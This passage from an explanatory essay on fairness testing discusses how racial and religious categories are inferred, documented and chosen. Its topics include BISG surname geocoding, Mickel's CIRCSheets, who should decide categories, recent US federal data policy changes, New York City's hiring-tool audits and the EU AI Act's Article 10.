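The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It takes the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to group $g$, and adjusts it by how common people from that group are in area $z$:

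$$P(g\mid s,z)=\frac{P(g\mid s)\,P(z\mid g)}{\sum_h P(h\mid s)\,P(z\mid h)}.$$

Suppose half the people with a particular surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in a certain area. The method then gives someone with that surname who lives in that area an 80% chance of being Black. Because the method relies on census categories, it cannot divide people more finely than the census does. Andrus and Villeneuve note that it groups Asians and Pacific Islanders together, although health and education researchers have worked hard to separate them.

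Wrong guesses can distort a test in either direction. Suppose a ride-hailing company has equal numbers of Black and white riders, who wait 6 and 4 minutes on average, a gap of 2 minutes. If the method puts a random fifth of each group in the other one, the averages become

$$0.8\times 6+0.2\times 4=5.6\quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\times 4+0.2\times 6=4.4,$$

and the gap shrinks to 1.2 minutes. But mistakes are seldom random. Suppose instead that half of the Black riders live in mostly Black areas and wait 8 minutes, while everyone else waits 4. If the method recognises only the riders in those areas as Black, the gap appears to be 4 minutes, twice its true size.

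A tester who has only the guesses cannot tell these cases apart. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, proved that fairness cannot be assessed from guessed labels without further assumptions about the labels. With suitable assumptions, they could recover the true values.

To check such assumptions, a tester needs some people's own answers. In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022) assessed racial guessing in practice using data from Uber users who had reported their own demographic details and agreed to share them for research. This is a good way to get a benchmark, although people who agree to share such details may differ from those who refuse. Because testers need these answers, a company that uses guessing can ask fewer people but still has to ask some.

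Rieke and colleagues also report that some critics fear demographic data encourage companies to adjust an algorithm when more radical changes are needed. Better guesses would not resolve this objection. Andrus and Villeneuve agree that using a system at all is sometimes the greater harm. A face recognition system that worked equally well on every ethnic group would still help a government track all of them. This is a reason to ask whether a system should exist before testing it for fairness, but the test is no less useful for systems that people will use anyway.

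### Filling in a CIRCSheet

Proposals differ on how much developers should write down when they publish their categories. Benthall and Haynes wanted a note on who assigned each racial label and when. Mickel's form, CIRCSheets, is much more detailed and has 25 questions in five parts.

In the first part, developers list the categories, explain why they chose them, and say whom the categories might hide. The second part covers what Mickel calls racialization, or how people come to be assigned to a race. Developers state who made that decision, on what basis, and how the records could be wrong. In the third part, they state which society the data come from and what could go wrong elsewhere. A model that learned what "Black" means in Australia, where the word can refer to Aboriginal people, might fail in the United States or South Africa. The fourth part covers multiracial people and groups,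 such as Latinos, that include several races. The last part covers the developers' and annotators' backgrounds and whom they consulted.

Suppose a London recruitment agency wants to sell 5,000 job application letters, each with a recruiter's rating, as training data for the job application chatbot imagined earlier. A shortened sheet might look like this.

| Part | The agency's answers |
|---|---|
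| Categories | White, Black, Asian, Mixed, Other. The agency already used these for its own records. They hide Sikhs, Jews, Iranians and Latin Americans. |
| Racialization | A recruiter chose one category after a video call. Nobody asked the applicants. Names and accents may have influenced the choice. |
| Cultural context | London, 2025. "Asian" mostly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent. The data are unsuitable for comparing Asian groups in the United States. |
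| Multiracial people and broad groups | One category each. Recruiters used "Mixed" only if an applicant mentioned having parents of different races. |
| Knowledge and background | Six recruiters, five of them white and British. The agency consulted no applicants. |

From these answers, the chatbot company can see that the data suit one purpose fairly well, testing whether recruiters gave lower ratings to applicants they took to be Black. The company cannot use the data to check how well the chatbot works for Sikhs, because Sikhs like Harpreet are counted under "Asian". Mateo, the Black Dominican, is probably counted under "Black", though he might have chosen a different category.

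Mickel filled in a sheet for COMPAS from published information and recorded many of the answers as unclear. Nobody documented why the data have six racial categories, whether defendants could choose more than one, or who decided. This is a sensible use of the form because it shows a researcher what to find out before relying on the data. But a developer can also complete the sheet by answering every question with "unclear" or "we had no reason". Mickel checked the form in conversations with scholars of sociology, Black studies and Latinx studies, which is some evidence that the questions are good. Those conversations could not show whether developers who fill it in choose better categories.

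The form covers only race and ethnicity. Most of it would work for religion or caste with small changes, but the developer would have to add a question about whether membership in a religion depends on belief, practice or descent, and one about whether the caste groups are ranked.

### Who should decide?

The third objection to explicit schemes is that they lend authority to whoever writes them. People who write unstated schemes have power too, and publishing a scheme at least shows who wrote it. But a published list can become a standard that other people must follow, so it matters who writes it.

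Governments have the strongest claim to write a list of categories that everyone uses. They can make figures comparable between hospitals, schools and employers, and citizens can object through consultations and elections. But their lists have to fit on a form, and a new government can change them for its own reasons.

Developers know their own products best. A company that makes a voice assistant may learn from complaints that the assistant fails for Glaswegians, a group no census lists. But a developer can also choose the scheme that makes its product look fair, or the definition of fairness that costs it least. Andrus and Villeneuve cite the insurance industry, which popularised "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk. Insurers then used statistics about groups to justify charging some people more for characteristics they could not change.

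Researchers have less to gain from a particular result, but most of the papers on race and fairness that Abdu and colleagues examined gave no reason for their categories. Researchers are also unelected, and the people they classify seldom find out that they have been classified.

Members of the groups know things that none of the others do. Andrus and Villeneuve describe Indigenous American tribes that collected their own data and rejected "blood quantum", a rule imposed from outside that bases membership on a person's fraction of tribal ancestry. Other groups could use a *data cooperative*, whose members pool their data and manage it together, or a *data trust*, in which an independent trustee manages it for them. A cooperative of Sikh users could decide who counts as Sikh, which companies may test their systems on its data, and what kind of fairness to test for.

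Such arrangements have problems too. Poor people may join mainly for the money, which would leave them with less privacy than others. The members' data may reveal things about people who never joined. A cooperative also needs someone who understands fairness tests. Developers have little reason to work with it unless the law or public pressure makes them.

It seems a mistake to let any one party decide the whole scheme, because it involves several different decisions. In most tests, individuals should decide which groups they belong to. A test for discrimination by sight is an exception, because it needs a record of what other people see. Members of a group are best placed to decide what to call it and which divisions within it matter. A statistician can say whether a group has enough people to measure anything. Legislators should set the minimum list of axes, because developers would sometimes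 drop religion or disability if they could. A developer can add groups to that list, but should not have the final say on the categories used to test its own product.

### When members of a group disagree

People disagree both between and within groups, so letting the groups decide the categories does not settle the matter. When Google researchers consulted believers about the researchers' scheme of religions, they found that Hindus and Buddhists wanted different things. Buddhists also disagree among themselves.

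Organisations also do not always represent everyone they speak for. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, told the Census Bureau that the Bureau's proposals would make Latinos less visible. That is a strong argument for keeping a Latino category. But Mickel points out that treating "Latino" as a race can hide Afro-Latinos, some of whom feel more accepted in Black communities than among lighter-skinned Latinos. They may want a Latino category and also want to be counted in another one.

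A majority's decision can also exclude people, so a group that rejects a government's blood rule may not adopt a more generous one. In 2007 voters in the Cherokee Nation removed the citizenship of most descendants of people whom Cherokees had once enslaved. In 2017 a federal court ruled that these descendants had a right to citizenship.

Sometimes a tester doesn't need to settle a disagreement about categories. Some Filipinos identify culturally as Latino, and Mickel notes that researchers have classified Filipinos sometimes as Asian and sometimes as Hispanic. A tester can run the test once with Filipinos among Asians, once with them among Hispanics and once with them as a separate group. If the result is the same each time, the dispute makes no difference to this test. If the results differ, the tester should publish all of them and explain why they differ. This works only if the records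 are detailed enough to regroup people, which is a good reason to collect detailed answers and merge them later.

A form still needs a definite set of boxes. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, most people who gave Sikh as their religion did not write it in as their ethnicity. This doesn't show that they object to an ethnic category, because writing an answer takes more effort than ticking a box. An optional Sikh box would let people choose it without forcing anyone else to. Adding options is usually fairer than picking one classification for everyone, although each option takes up space on the form and makes the groups smaller.

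Some people do not want to be counted at all. A Dalit who has hidden her caste from her employer has good reason to refuse, even if Dalit organisations want the figures. The company should not treat her differently for refusing, or fill in her missing answer by guessing from her surname.

### The American standard in late 2026

Laws settle some of these questions, though often by referring to a list in another law. The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) 2024 standard is still in force, but federal agencies have been slow to adopt it. OMB (2025) moved the final compliance deadline from March to September 2029. OMB (2026) then gave the main agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans, 18 months after the original deadline, and left the other deadlines unchanged.

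The delays may be more than administrative. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that an official named Calabria had said publicly that the government was reviewing the new categories and might not use them at all. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*, the Census Bureau has dropped the new combined question from the 2027 American Community Survey, a large yearly survey. NPR reports that the bureau's separate proposal to stop asking about race in the 2030 census would also ban a question about sexual orientation.

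For now, Leila has a category in the standard but not on most forms. The standard covers only race and ethnicity, so it leaves out religion and caste. It binds only federal agencies. AI companies don't have to follow it, but in practice they use data that agencies have already sorted.

Employers' records are disappearing faster. Since 1966, larger American companies have had to report the race and sex of their workers to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which used the figures to look for signs of discrimination. The requirement covered tens of thousands of companies, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). In December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end it (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

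*Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) summarises the sociologist Paul Starr's case against both changes. The employer reports cover about 50 million workers. Researchers use census population figures to calculate each group's rates of birth, death and disease. If a hospital records 40 deaths among Brazilians, for example, researchers can't tell whether that is a high number without knowing how many Brazilians there are. Pollsters also use the census to check whether their samples are representative.

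### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* describes the main duty. Employers who use such a tool must have it audited for bias every year and publish the results by sex, race and ethnicity. For each group $g$, the auditor divides the share of applicants whom the tool selects, $s_g$, by the share for the group that it selects most often:

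$$\text{impact ratio}_g=\frac{s_g}{\max_h s_h}.$$

If a tool selects 50% of white men, the highest rate of any group, and 30% of Asian women, the ratio for Asian women is 0.6. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it.

New York City took the race and ethnicity categories for its audits from existing federal reporting, according to National Law Review's *NYC DCWP Adopts Rules to Implement Law Governing Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The EEOC has now voted to end the employer reports that use these categories, so the city may need to write its own list.

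It would have good reasons to. The federal employer form uses older categories, which class Leila as white. It puts Hispanic people of every race in one group, so Mateo is counted only as Hispanic. Its standard options for sex are limited to two. The audits do not cover religion, age or disability, so a tool that rejected every Sikh or everyone over 60 could have perfect ratios. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids noisy figures but removes the groups the employer is least likely to know about.

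A good list would still need to be enforced. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". Among other problems, the city had handled complaints badly and reviewed employers' compliance inaccurately.

### The European Union's AI Act

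The European Union's AI Act of 2024 names no racial or religious groups, but it makes it easier to collect the data needed to test for bias. Article 10 relaxes privacy rules so that developers of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools, may use sensitive data, such as race and religion, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The conditions address several of the risks described above. The developer must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not work. It must limit access to the data, not share them with others, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the companies that use them.

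The article permits but does not require developers to collect sensitive data. They must examine their training data for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, but they choose the groups, how finely to divide them, and who counts as a member. One company could test religion with "Christian", "Muslim" and "other", and another could use the 14 groups that Israelsen and colleagues chose. The documentation that the Act requires goes mainly to regulators, so Harpreet would probably never learn which list a company had used on him.
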